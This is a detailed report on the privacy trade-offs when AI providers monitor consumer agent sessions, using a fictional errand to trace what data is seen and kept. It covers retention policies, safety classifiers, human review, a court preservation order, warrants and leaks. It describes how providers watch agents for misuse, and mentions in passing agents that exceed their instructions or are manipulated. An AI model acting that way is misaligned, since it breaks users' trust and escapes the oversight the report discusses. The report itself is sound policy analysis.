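# Privacy costs of provider monitoring of consumer AI agents

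## Consumer agents and who is in a position to watch them

A consumer agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a private person by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment account. OpenAI launched an early one, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. OpenAI's current version, called a "dot", reached subscribers on the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan in December 2026, including those in Europe. Anthropic, Google and Meta have rivals on the market or in testing. The company behind an agent can usually read what the agent reads and see what it does. This access helps the company catch fraud and agents that go beyond their instructions, but it also gives the company a detailed record of users' lives.

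### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

If someone asks a chatbot how to get money back on a television, it writes advice, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. An agent with access to the person's mailbox and a browser can find the receipt, read the shop's price-match policy and file the claim. OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives a similar example. Without being asked to look, the dot notices that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

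Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for including a system among the 30 agent products catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The system must work with little human supervision and pursue a general goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must also be able to change things, which in practice means write access to a computer, and handle vague requests across different kinds of task. They also point out that a chatbot often does harm when somebody acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

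What an agent reads matters as much for privacy as what it writes. To find one receipt, an agent searches a mailbox that also contains many other people's information. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), William Malcolm, an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an agent that goes through someone's contacts to send event invitations. Those contacts are third parties, meaning people whose data an agent handles but who are not its users. Most of them will never know that the agent handled their data.

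### The cycle of model call, tool call and result

Underneath, an agent is a loop. The language model takes in text and images and produces text, and that is all it does. A program around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, does everything else. One turn of the television refund might go like this:

1. Model call: the harness packs the user's request, a list of available tools and the history of the task so far into one long input, and sends it to the model.
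2. Tool call: the model replies with a structured instruction, say, to search the mailbox for a receipt from the shop. The harness checks that the user has allowed this and runs the search.
3. Result: the mail service returns the matching messages. The harness adds them to the history, and the next turn starts with a longer input.

An agent might take ten turns or fifty to claim a refund. The model has no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the history again each time, though products shorten or summarise it when it grows too long. By the end, the company running the model has received the request, the receipt, any other email the search turned up, the shop's pages and the text of the claim. The loop sends the company this data whether or not it wants to monitor anyone.

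The newest agents' tools also increasingly run on machines the user does not own. Dots have their own cloud computer and can work around the clock, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Claude Duet, Anthropic's agent for professionals and small-business owners, also runs in the cloud. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet* describes a virtual machine with its own browser that checks the user's inbox and calendar every few hours while the user's laptop and phone are off.

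### The parties and what each can see

Seven kinds of party may see some part of the refund. The table shows the usual position; individual products differ.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Approval requests, the outcome, and any activity log the product offers | The emails and pages the agent read on the way, unless the user goes looking |
| Model company | Every input to the model, including emails, pages and tool results | The user's name and account, if another company runs the product |
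| Agent product company | The same material, plus the account, settings and approvals | Very little |
| Device or browser maker | What the agent does on that device or in that browser | Nearly everything, if the agent runs on a remote machine |
| Cloud host | Stored data and traffic, mostly encrypted; in principle, data in memory | Permission to look, under normal contracts |
| Website or mail service | Its own part: a search, a page visit, a form | The instruction behind it, and events elsewhere |
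| Payment service | Amount, merchant and time | The reason for the payment |

Websites may see even less than the table suggests, because they often cannot tell an agent from a person. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of their 30 agents published stable identifiers that a site could check. Six made their traffic look like ordinary Chrome traffic. Only ChatGPT agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which let sites verify their origin. One response is to block agents. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shopping site soon after launch, citing privacy and security risks, The Indian Express reports.

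Payments show that a designer can choose what each party sees. OpenAI built its ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa, and says that it hides the card details from both the dot and the shop, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*. This helps protect users from a shop or a manipulated agent that would misuse the card number. The assurance covers only the card number, though, and the purchase is still part of a session that OpenAI runs.

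One company often fills several rows of the table. For dots, OpenAI supplies the model, the agent product, the remote computer and the wallet. Google may fill the most rows, since it makes Android, Chrome and Gmail as well as the Gemini models. Giret (2026) reports in *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf* that Gemini has been able to check out with Google Pay for users in the US since November 2026. Card networks are still involved. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) describes card payments through Visa and Mastercard tokens, which are numbers that replace the real card number. But a user of Gmail, Chrome and Gemini who buys something this way has dealt with Google at almost every step.

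Nearly all the products in the Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a session with a start-up's agent commonly passes through two companies, each of which could read much of it. The word "provider" covers both the company that runs the model and the company that runs the agent product, if it could read the sessions. When the two are separate, the distinction matters because the model company may hold the content without the customer's name, while the product company holds both.

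### Processing, monitoring, retention, human review and training

People who worry that a company is "reading their data" may have any of five activities in mind, and a company that denies one of them has not denied the others. In the refund case they look like this:

- Processing a request is the work needed to do the task. The model takes in the receipt in order to write the claim.
- Monitoring is the examination of sessions, by software or people, to find misuse or unwanted agent behaviour. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) scores the claim for signs of refund fraud.
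- Retention means keeping session content after the task or request is over. The receipt and a screenshot of the claim form stay on a server after the shop has paid.
- Human review happens when a person looks at the content. An employee opens the session that the classifier flagged and reads the receipt.
- Training uses sessions to change a model. The company adds the session to a set of examples from which its next model learns to fill in claim forms.

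Lawyers use the first word differently. In data protection law "processing" covers nearly anything anyone does with personal data, all five activities included.

Monitoring and retention can occur together or separately. A provider can run a classifier on a request and then discard the request immediately, or store sessions for months without anyone opening them. A session record is everything stored about one task: the instructions, the pages and files the agent read, screenshots, tool calls, the model's reasoning and the results. How long providers keep these records varies considerably between products and settings.

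Users are most likely to know about the training setting, which probably does less than many of them assume. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent lists four reasons why authorised staff or outside contractors may view a user's content, including screenshots: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason, though access for the other three is controlled and logged. Human review therefore overlaps with monitoring but is broader, because a support worker who opens a session at the customer's request isn't looking for misuse.

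### What oversight consists of

Oversight also involves several tasks. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. That definition suits the document's focus on real-time supervision, but consumer agents also need someone to work out what went wrong afterwards, because many of their mistakes will surface days later, when a parcel arrives or a friend asks about a strange email. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on agents, notes that organisations can already review an agent's actions live or in retrospect.

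Oversight means observing an agent, judging its conduct, intervening to stop or correct it, and reconstructing events afterwards. A party may be able to do one of these without the others. A bank can decline a card having seen only the payment, and a user can watch an agent click through a shop's website without knowing whether it has misread the returns policy. Judging is especially hard because the same action, such as sending a bank statement to an accountant, may be exactly what the user wanted or a serious leak, and only someone who knows the instruction can tell which. Reconstruction requires someone to have kept a record, whereas the other three can, at least in principle, use data that disappears a moment later.

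### Why the job tends to fall to the provider

A firm that gives its staff agents can do some of the monitoring itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, administrators of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for workplace tasks, decide which tools the agent can connect to and which actions it can take. The article also describes a Compliance API, which lets the firm's own software fetch records and is meant to provide oversight of conversations and actions at scale. A large firm will also have a security team to read those records and a contract with the provider that it can enforce.

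To oversee an agent, a household has a stop button and whatever the product displays. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that OpenAI has given dots an activity view where users can watch and stop tasks. Many products have offered less. Of the 30 agents in the Index, ten showed detailed traces of their actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent.

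Better displays would help, but users' lack of attention is the bigger obstacle, because people buy an always-on agent so that they don't have to watch it. OpenAI advertises that the latest dots are less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. This is a sensible improvement, but it also gives users fewer occasions to check on the agent. The ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge or skills to manage the rules that govern an agent, or to deal with problems when it works at a speed or complexity they cannot follow, and it puts responsibility on suppliers. Expertise doesn't fully solve the problem either. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Reading a scan is a different task from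 supervising an agent, but tired people at home are unlikely to do better.

The provider is therefore often the only professional party that can see the whole session. The bank's fraud team sees only the payment, and the shop's sees only the order. In some cases, such as when a hobbyist runs an open model on a home computer, no provider sees anything. Even a provider that can watch a session may not watch it well. The ICO is unsure whether organisations can keep up with a growing number of agents, and suggests that they may need other agents to supervise those agents.

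### The central question

The access that lets a provider oversee an agent also exposes people's private information. If a company can notice an agent forwarding a medical letter to the wrong address, it is because the company can read the letter. Privacy International, a campaign group, fears in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that agents will generate new datasets about their users, share data at an unprecedented scale, and store it beyond the users' reach. It also sees commercial pressure in the same direction, because an agent becomes more useful the more data it can access. But agents also have real failures that need catching. How much of what providers can see does oversight need, and could they give up the rest without leaving agents unsupervised?

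The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. It places the main duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. One of its principles, data minimisation, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and the UK's version uses the same wording. Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary for businesses, argues that autonomous agents are structurally prone to break this principle and several others. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does not expect to publish its own guidance on agents until spring 2027.

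An enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment designed so that the operator of the machine cannot read the data inside. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine could then read it. An enclave aims to prevent this, so that a company could run a model on a user's email without being able to read the email.

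Attestation gives the user some reason to believe that the remote machine is what the company claims. The machine's hardware signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running, and the user's device checks this fingerprint against a list of approved versions before sending any data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a remote AI service for Apple devices, relies on a check of this kind. A valid attestation identifies the software, but people still have to inspect the code to find out whether it has flaws or secretly copies data elsewhere.

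## What a provider sees in an agent session and how long it keeps it

Suppose Marta types this to an agent: "Move my clinic appointment on Thursday to next week, and let Daniel know I can make the budget meeting after all." Daniel is a colleague. Marta has given the agent access to her email, calendar and contacts, and it can use a browser. The agent has to find out for itself which clinic she means, when she is free, how the clinic handles changes and which Daniel to write to.

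### One errand, step by step

Marta is fictional, but nothing in her inbox is unusual. The last column assumes a product that stores its sessions.

| Step | What the agent reads or writes | Did Marta type it? | Other people's data | What the provider may store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the instruction | Her 21 words | Yes | Daniel's name | The chat |
| 2. Search the inbox for the clinic | The appointment letter, an old test result, a message from her sister about the same clinic | No | The doctor and the sister | The emails the search returned |
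| 3. Check the calendar | Two weeks of entries | No | Everyone she is due to meet | The entries |
| 4. Use the clinic's portal | Her date of birth, the reason for the visit, the free slots | Only her password, which some products hide from the model | The doctor, and her children if they share the account | Page text or screenshots, and sign-in cookies |
| 5. Look up Daniel's address | Every contact called Daniel | No | All the Daniels | The search results |
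| 6. Write to Daniel | An email that the model composes | No | Daniel | The email |

Nearly everything in the second column except the password reaches the company that runs the model. Marta typed 21 words, but the agent may have read several thousand, many of them about other people.

The session record can also contain facts that nobody wrote down. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the model's "thinking steps" among the information collected about users. To write a tactful email to Daniel, a model might reason that the appointment is with an oncologist and that Marta probably wouldn't want a colleague to know. A good assistant should reason this way, but the record now contains a plain statement that Marta may have cancer, which someone would previously have had to infer from a letter and a web page.

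Providers' advice to users doesn't fit this errand well. Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This is sensible advice for a chatbot, where the user chooses what to type, but Marta entered nothing confidential and the agent fetched it all. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the company's browser extension for health information or on sites that contain other people's personal information, and Marta's errand involves both. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* is more permissive. It lists scheduling appointments as a suggested use, although the agent should ask for confirmation before it opens sites with highly sensitive health data.

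### Where the browser runs

The agent could use a browser on the provider's computers, an extension in Marta's own browser, or software on her laptop that calls a model in the cloud. The model company receives the clinic's letter in all three cases, but the setup affects what else the company receives and what remains on its machines afterwards.

OpenAI's cloud browser, which is part of ChatGPT Work on most paid plans, runs on a remote computer. When it reaches the clinic's sign-in page, it pauses so Marta can enter her password in a separate form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the password goes directly to the remote browser, the model never sees it, and ChatGPT doesn't store it. The browser stays signed in until the session expires or Marta clears its data, so a computer that OpenAI runs may still be able to open her clinic portal next week. The cloud browser can't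 access the open tabs, history or saved passwords on her own device. Google's remote browser likewise holds sign-in cookies and page content. Google also gives its agent a remote computer, where the agent saves notes and code for its tasks. Google warns that these files can include sensitive data.

An extension works in the browser Marta already uses, where she may be signed in to the clinic. Her cookies can stay on her laptop, but the agent works in the same browser as her other accounts. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it is using, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. If the portal shows her past diagnoses next to the button for changing an appointment, the diagnoses are included too. When Claude works without asking for approval at each step, an automated check screens its actions for risk. The check has access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic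 can keep a copy in its record of the check, in addition to the one in the conversation.

Google's Gemini in Chrome may collect page content that Marta cannot see on her screen. Google also logs page content to her account temporarily without showing it in her activity history. The agent may also switch to Google's remote browser partway through a task, for example if she shuts her laptop, and the task would then leave data in both browsers.

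Software on the laptop can keep files, and sometimes the conversation history, off the provider's servers, but it still has to send the model whatever the model needs. Anthropic's computer-use tool, for instance, works from screenshots of the display, which could include a private message that pops up. Anthropic deletes these screenshots from its systems within 30 days by default, according to its *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?*. Anthropic's *User identity and local data* explains that a version of Claude Desktop that runs through another company's platform needs no Anthropic account and keeps its history on the device, though the requests then go to the other company.

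Storing an agent's history locally makes oversight harder. In spring 2026 Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, stored its conversations only on the user's computer. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* treats this as a serious problem, because the university could not see which files the agent had opened or investigate an incident. By August Anthropic had put Cowork inside its Chrome extension, and conversations in the browser's side panel had become part of the user's history, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. Users can now reopen those sessions on their other devices. A person who chose Cowork in May for its local storage would have needed to notice this change to know that browser conversations were handled differently.

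How an agent reads something can matter as much as which machine it runs on. A connector, a direct software link to a service such as Gmail, can return only the emails that match a search, whereas a screenshot of the inbox shows every subject line on the page. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* said that Anthropic could train on data from the Chrome extension with the user's permission, but not on raw content from connectors unless somebody copied it into the conversation. Whether a letter from a clinic was eligible for training could therefore depend on how Claude opened it.

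### Consumer terms in 2026

The table compares personal accounts at the three companies whose models powered nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index. Most entries come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice. Each date is a day when the terms appeared on the company's own page. Two of the OpenAI entries describe ChatGPT agent, which the company has since replaced with ChatGPT Work.

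| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content stored | Chats and saved files (18 Nov 2026); cloud-browser cookies and sign-ins (28 Nov 2026) | Chats and coding sessions (10 July 2026); browser side-panel sessions (29 Nov 2026) | Chats, uploads, website information, remote-browser data (26 Oct 2026) |
| Screenshots | ChatGPT agent kept them with the chat (5 Sept 2026) | Part of the conversation in Claude in Chrome (29 Nov 2026) | Collected from the remote browser and during Android tasks (26 Oct 2026) |
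| Default period | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats (18 Nov 2026) | No fixed limit; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training (10 July 2026) | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit (26 Oct 2026) |
| After the user deletes a chat | Permanent deletion within 30 days, except de-identified chats and security or legal needs (18 Nov 2026) | Deletion from back-end systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal needs, disputes and violations (10 July 2026) | Chats that people have reviewed stay for up to 3 years (26 Oct 2026) |
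| Human review | ChatGPT agent: abuse, security, support, legal matters, and training unless the user opted out (5 Sept 2026) | Anthropic may analyse conversations flagged for safety review (Nov 2025) | A subset of chats, to improve services and for safety (26 Oct 2026) |
| Flagged content | No stated period; longer where security or legal duties require (18 Nov 2026) | Up to 2 years for content, up to 7 for safety scores (10 July 2026) | No stated period; longer for security, fraud and abuse prevention (26 Oct 2026) |

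Google appears to offer the shortest retention of the three, 72 hours, but only when a setting called Keep activity is off. With it off, Google also doesn't use chats to improve its models unless the user sends feedback. But Keep activity must be on for Gemini to use its remote browser, its remote computer, or connected Workspace apps such as Gmail. So if Marta wants Gemini to read the clinic's letter and use the portal for her in the remote browser, she has to let Google save her chats and use them for training, with help from human reviewers. She can shorten the retention period or delete the task afterwards, but deleting it won't remove a copy that a reviewer has already seen.

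Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects people more in a chatbot conversation about recipes than in an agent session. Removing the account from Marta's chat doesn't by itself remove her name and date of birth from the clinic's letter in the chat. The de-identified data that Anthropic may keep for five years could also still identify people, unless the company strips identifying details from the content.

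Deletion takes several steps, and users could easily miss one. If Marta deletes the clinic's letter from Gmail, the copy in her Gemini activity stays. If she then deletes the activity, the remote browser's data stays until she clears it in a separate menu. Deleting a ChatGPT chat also doesn't sign the cloud browser out of the clinic's portal or remove files saved separately from the chat. In the Mac app, these files can include screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, some users see a box for deleting the files along with the chat, while others have to remove them by hand. Marta's sister and her doctor have no access to any of these menus.

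Of the three companies, only Anthropic specifies how long it keeps flagged content. It deserves credit for that, but the periods are long. If an automated system mistook Marta's errand for an attempt to get into someone else's medical records, Anthropic could keep for two years a chat that she might have deleted the same day. It could keep the safety score for five years after the content was gone, when nobody could check whether the score was right. If Marta presses the thumbs-down button because Claude chose the wrong slot, Anthropic also keeps the data associated with her feedback for five years.

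Retention terms can change quickly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company could take up to 90 days to remove deleted chats and screenshots from ChatGPT agent. The current limit for ChatGPT chats is 30 days.

### What firms can get and households cannot

Developers who build their own agents usually reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. In November 2026, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer if needed to comply with the law or protect against harm. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. If a start-up builds an appointment agent this way, OpenAI may therefore hold a month of its customers' clinic letters, even if the start-up keeps nothing itself.

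Approved business customers can ask for zero data retention, a contractual setting under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or outputs after processing. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, and encrypted cache data can stay on its machines for up to 24 hours. It can also exclude particular models from a customer's zero data retention when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

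The most relevant exception is OpenAI's agents endpoint, the part of its API for running agents. OpenAI lists it as ineligible for zero data retention and keeps the stored state until the customer deletes it, probably because whoever runs the agent's loop has to store the task's history between steps. A developer can avoid this by running the loop on its own servers and sending each step through a different endpoint that is eligible, but the history then sits in the developer's database. If a start-up advertises zero data retention to Marta, she would need to ask whether it means OpenAI's copy or the start-up's.

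Anthropic's policy shows how much data retention differs between business and consumer customers. In June 2026 the company began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, to catch misuse that only shows up across many requests. Firms with zero data retention had to give it up to use those models. The change made no difference to consumers, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, because the company already retained their inputs and outputs. Anthropic also assured the affected firms that only a small group of approved staff can review their content, that every access is recorded in a tamper-proof log, and that some firms can add encryption keys they manage themselves.

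By November, Anthropic had partly relented for business customers. In *Covered Models*, it offers eligible firms zero data retention with its Fable models for a limited time, for their own internal applications, until they can move to a system that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves. Households have no equivalent. OpenAI's zero data retention never applied to the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In *Gemini in Chrome*, Google promises business users that, without permission, no person will review their content and no model outside their organisation will train on it.

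Some business terms are no better than consumer terms. Anthropic keeps flagged content from commercial customers for two years and their safety scores for seven, as it does for consumers. Firms that use ordinary chat products also build up saved histories, much as consumers do.

Firms get the stronger promises partly because they can refuse to buy without them. A hospital, for example, has legal duties and commitments to its patients, and OpenAI argued in August that compulsory retention can conflict with both. The Next Web notes that *The Wall Street Journal* saw OpenAI's announcement as a bid for Anthropic customers who disliked the 30-day rule. Marta has far less bargaining power, because if she cancels a $20 subscription over a retention period, the company probably won't find out why.

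A firm can also do some of the policing itself. OpenAI approves customers before it stops logging their content, and makes them responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. If Marta made the same promise, she would be supervising herself, and a fraudster with a stolen card could make it just as easily. This seems to me the best argument for treating households differently from firms, though it only supports keeping data for as long as it takes to detect misuse.

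Convenience explains some of the rest. People want to reopen old chats and have an agent remember which clinic they use, so keeping a history until the user deletes it is a reasonable default. But convenience doesn't explain why reviewers' copies should survive deletion, or why an agent should stop working when its user declines to keep a history. Consumer products can keep data for less time. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* described an optional memory feature in the company's browser that deleted the contents of web pages as soon as it had summarised them, and deleted the summaries within seven days. Some Mac users could have the summaries made on their own device. An agent needs page content for longer than a memory feature does, since it may have to return to the portal several times. Marta's errand might require keeping that content for a few days, but the shortest automatic deletion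 period Google offers for agent tasks is three months.

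## What stored sessions can cost users and other people

A privacy cost is a change in who can learn something about a person, or in what they can do with it. Before Marta's errand, her clinic and her email company held the letter about her appointment. Afterwards, the agent's provider may also hold a copy, along with a model-generated guess that she has cancer. That copy would expose her without harming her if nobody opened it, but she would be harmed if an employer read it and passed her over for promotion. Some privacy costs are justified, as when police read a kidnapper's messages.

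Marta's session could reach other people in five ways. Even if nobody reads it, she could lose out if the thought of being watched stops her from asking for help.

| Route | Who gains | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Litigants, police | Stored content; account data is enough to name a user | Court cases over chatbots |
| Breach or accidental publication | Strangers | Usually stored content; account data can leak separately | Several chatbot incidents |
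| Staff access | Employees, contractors | Stored content or live reading | Routine review of chats; abuse at other consumer companies |
| Reuse for another purpose | The provider, advertisers | Stored content, or a profile made during live reading | Laboratory tests on chatbot prompts |
| Referral to police | Police | Live reading or stored content, plus account data to identify the user | Cases at a chatbot company and a photo service |
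| Self-censorship | Nobody | Only the belief that someone may be watching | Studies of web use and of a virtual interviewer |

Deleting content promptly would help most against the first two routes. It would help less against referrals, because a provider can read a session live, report it and keep only the report.

### The New York Times case and the limits of a deletion promise

A provider can delete data as promised only if the law allows it. For more than four months in 2025, a US court barred OpenAI from deleting most consumer chats.

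The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company copied millions of its articles. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their work, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of them. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI pointed to its users' wishes and to privacy laws around the world, but did not say it would set the data aside.

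On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In a formal objection filed in June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably were, but the order also covered deleted chats about private matters such as illness or divorce.

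The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who used the API without zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no data to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties had agreed to. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites. In October OpenAI said that the remaining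 data was from April to September 2025, that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that it would not hand the data to anyone "at this time". A chat that a user in Ohio deleted in June 2025 may therefore still be on OpenAI's servers, but one deleted by a user in Dublin should not be.

The publishers did obtain other chats. Their main sample was 20 million conversations drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, so it predates the preservation order and is separate from the deleted chats that OpenAI set aside. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that Enterprise and Edu customers were again exempt, and that the exemption now also covered all API customers and those on the Business plan (formerly Team). OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats involving the publishers' work. Wang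 rejected this, and Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied.

Stein reasoned in part that users had voluntarily submitted their communications to OpenAI, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains. That fairly describes someone who types a question into a chatbot. It describes Marta less well, since she typed 21 words and the agent fetched the rest, and it doesn't describe her sister at all.

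In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as anonymous and "recently discovered", and say the privacy safeguards were still to be negotiated. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) noted that Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million in a parallel case.

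The wider lawsuit continues. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of continuing to delete logs after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also complained that it had redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they were "unusable". OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

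For months, users in this case lost the ability to delete their conversations. The opposing side also received millions of private conversations, with identifying details removed. It is unknown whether anyone recognised a user in them. Heavy redaction lowers the risk of recognition but, if the publishers' complaint is right, it also made the chats less useful as evidence.

### Warrants

Police can demand chats as well, usually about one suspect at a time. In October 2025 Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported on what he called the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents were investigating a child abuse website, and its suspected administrator had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The agents asked OpenAI for the identity, other chats and payment details of the person who had typed those prompts. They eventually identified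 their suspect from things he had told them himself.

Few people would object to this search, but it shows that police can use a warrant to find a person from what they wrote, as well as to get the chats of someone they have already identified. If OpenAI had kept no chats, it could still have handed over the account details of a user the police named, but it could not have searched for whoever wrote a particular prompt.

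A warrant for an agent's records would probably produce much more, perhaps including a year of other people's emails. Police could often get those emails from the email provider anyway, but the agent's records would add the model's reasoning about them and perhaps copies of messages the suspect had since deleted.

### Leaks, accidental publication and curious staff

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, notes that an attacker can compromise any data stored on a server. The article addresses businesses, but the point applies equally to households.

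The best-known chatbot incidents have come from bugs and confusing designs. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. In summer 2025 Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link. The users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, but many evidently didn't understand what that meant, and OpenAI withdrew the option. Weeks later Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in search results. Users had published them just by pressing Grok's share button.

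Account data can leak without chats. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some API users from Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used. The breach involved no chats, so it could also have happened to a provider with zero data retention.

Providers' own staff are a smaller audience, but they may be able to view stored sessions without breaking in. Providers openly send some chats to reviewers, and Anthropic logs each time an approved reviewer opens flagged content. Such logging should deter snooping, which has been a serious problem at companies without it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms over several months. Ring paid $5.8 million to settle. No case this serious is publicly known at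 a large AI provider, but agents' screenshots and emails would tempt the same kind of employee.

### Reuse for another purpose

Providers could also use a session for purposes its user never intended, such as advertising. Removing names and other identifying details offers only limited protection. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a user who is 35, lives in Mountain View, was recently diagnosed with depression and wants a therapist. A filter can remove the age and town, but the request still reveals the diagnosis.

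Researchers tested what they could still infer from real chatbot conversations after a filter had removed identifying details from the prompts. Their profiler labeled each prompt using a standard list of interests and attributes that advertisers use, and it recovered an average of 1.93 labels per prompt. The test measured what a curious provider could infer, but it didn't examine what any provider does with its users' chats.

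Yang and Iqbal also report that some agents have begun to include advertising and tracking services, and they cite studies in which chatbots exposed conversations to outside companies that didn't need them. They propose using a small model on the user's device to disguise sensitive parts of a prompt before it is sent. In their evaluation, this worked well on single prompts. An agent would be harder to protect because most of its input comes from inboxes and web pages after the user has finished typing.

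A provider doesn't need to keep sessions to profile people. It could read one, add "cancer patient" to Marta's profile and delete everything else.

### Referral to police, and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then shot herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, says automated systems picked out conversations describing gun violence. OpenAI told CP24 (2026) that its staff considered telling the police but decided the chats did not warrant it. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, the force confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

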